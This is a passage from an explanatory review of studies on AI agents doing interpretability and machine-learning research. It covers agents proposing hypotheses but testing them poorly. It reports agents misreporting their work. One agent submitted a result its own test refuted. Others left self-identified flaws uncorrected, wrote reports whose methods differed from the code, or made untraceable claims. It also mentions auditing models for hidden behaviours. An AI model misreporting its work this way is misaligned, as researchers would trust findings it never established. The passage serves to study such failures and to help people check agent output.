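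This habit is risky on a naturally trained model. Khan and colleagues tried three of the agents on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Some components seem to carry the answer, but removing them has little effect. Claude described eight of the ten correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had described the synthetic tasks best, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

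### Misreading a result and ignoring one

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for the one that best represents a given concept. The agents wrote their own test sentences and could see how strongly each feature responded.

For the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a feature that scored 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.54. It correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters c-a-t, rejected it, and found a better one. For Portuguese, the same model sensibly compared a Portuguese sentence with its Spanish and English translations. Its chosen feature scored higher on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), which refuted the choice, but the model submitted the feature anyway.

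The best agent scored 65.82 overall, while reference features that people had selected scored 85.56. The gap doesn't measure how well people search compared with agents, because nobody timed people on the same search with the same tools.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested much longer projects. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, about six days for each, and $3,000 for running the model. The papers' authors then reviewed the results. Both thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but both rejected the agents' finished papers.

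The agents had dropped those hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In one project, on detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals held no usable signal. One of the original authors called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the project, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

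In one logged case, an agent raised the right rival explanation for its result but didn't test it. The case comes from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 800 runs on 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. The task was to forecast the heating and cooling needs of buildings. The agent reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%, but the network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review of its own work, the agent wrote that the network was "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network would have settled whether it was broken, but the agent didn't do this and left the 22.4% figure in the first lines of the abstract.

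Fei and colleagues found that the agent identified a critical flaw and then left it uncorrected in 82.5% of the runs. The AI judge that classified the runs agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50, but the researchers are less confident in its labels for this group of failures than for others, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### Are proposing and discarding separate abilities?

Together these studies suggest that agents are good at proposing hypotheses and bad at discarding them, but they don't show that the two are separate abilities. Khan and colleagues come closest to measuring both. Their three strong models tied at proposing, so the differences between those models' test plans can't show whether better proposers are better testers. The fourth model was worst at both. If the abilities were separate, one would expect some agents to propose badly and test well, and none of these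 studies has found one.

Sheshadri and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from AuditBench, that it is hard to generate the right hypothesis but easy to verify whether evidence supports one. Both teams may be right about their own tasks. A component in a tiny counting program has only a few plausible jobs, so the harder step is writing correct code to intervene on the network and test them. In AuditBench, a hidden behaviour could be almost anything, but a few messages are enough to test a specific guess, such as whether the model flatters people.

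"Discarding" also covers several skills. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but got only half its code to run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its code reliably but planned worse tests. This is the clearest separation of abilities in any of these studies, and both abilities are part of testing. Opus 5 misread a result, and the forecasting agent read its result correctly but changed nothing. Proposing may also cover more than one skill, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had good first ideas but no good later ones.

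The 2025 auditing agent held on to its early hypotheses for too long, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave theirs up too soon. An instruction to discard hypotheses more readily would have helped the auditing agent but worsened the other agents' performance.

There is little evidence on whether any of this holds for people. The students in Wason's experiment also proposed a rule quickly and tested it badly, but their task was a number puzzle. The human researchers in Kirgis and colleagues' study began with ideas like the agents' and produced much better papers, which suggests that the agents' starting ideas were not what held them back, but the researchers also had months to work and far more computing power. Nobody has given people and agents the same interpretability problem and scored each step separately.

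Tools and prompts account for some of the failures. In AuditBench, the same investigator did far better when a second model wrote its test inputs. When it had to write the inputs for the text-completion tool itself, it left the tool unused in two thirds of the runs. Many of the coding errors Khan and colleagues recorded involved array shapes or an unfamiliar software library. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to produce a paper and gave them no option to report failure, which may have encouraged the negative-results paper. But when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, they saw most of the same problems.

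Fei and colleagues argue that the models cause the failures, because the same failures occurred in all eight combinations of model and software they tested. But each model ran in only one piece of software, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code, so the design can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software. Fei and colleagues leave open whether a better set-up could fix the problem. They suggest, for example, blocking a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim that it criticised in its own review.

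*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system roughly along these lines, with separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments and verifying results. The system reproduced 16 published papers more reliably than Claude Code. It also had a library of 32 interpretability methods and a database of earlier findings, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the separate verification contributed.

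The evidence supports a more modest claim, which is that a sensible hypothesis from an agent is no guarantee of a sound test.

### Before relying on an agent's conclusion

When an agent reports that it found no effect, the first thing to check is whether the experiment ran. Khan and colleagues' agent had five attempts to run its code in each stage and then had to draw a conclusion from whatever evidence it had. In such a system, a hypothesis can lack support only because the code kept crashing.

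The next check is whether the test was large enough. If an intervention changes a model's answer on 10% of prompts, the chance of seeing no change is about 12% with 20 prompts (0.9^20) and less than 1 in 30,000 with 100. As with any null result, it also helps to run the same code on a case with a known effect. The conclusion should be no broader than the search. A finding that six particular signals didn't work may be useful even when the evidence doesn't justify concluding that no signal exists.

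A write-up needs different checks, because it may describe work that the agent never did. In 72.1% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the report described a method that differed from the code, and in 60.5% it made claims that couldn't be traced to anything the agent had run. The evidence is usually in the agent's working folder. A researcher can trace the main number in the abstract back to the output that produced it, and search the agent's notes for doubts missing from the summary. If the write-up claims that a component does something, the researcher should check that the agent ran an intervention, and look at the result on the control examples. A quick look at the Portuguese and English scores would have been enough to catch Opus 5's mistake.

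If the circuit is famous, the agent may be remembering the answer. Testing the agent on a version of the model trained from a different random seed makes any memorised head numbers useless, though the agent could still guess the heads' general roles.

Other agents can do some of this checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that examines the code and data of interpretability projects along with the paper. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. But a checker that always finds fault doesn't help researchers tell good work from bad. The agents' own reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study never accepted a draft, and since both papers were poor, nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one. Before trusting such a checker, researchers can test it on a mix of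 sound write-ups and ones in which they have planted an error.
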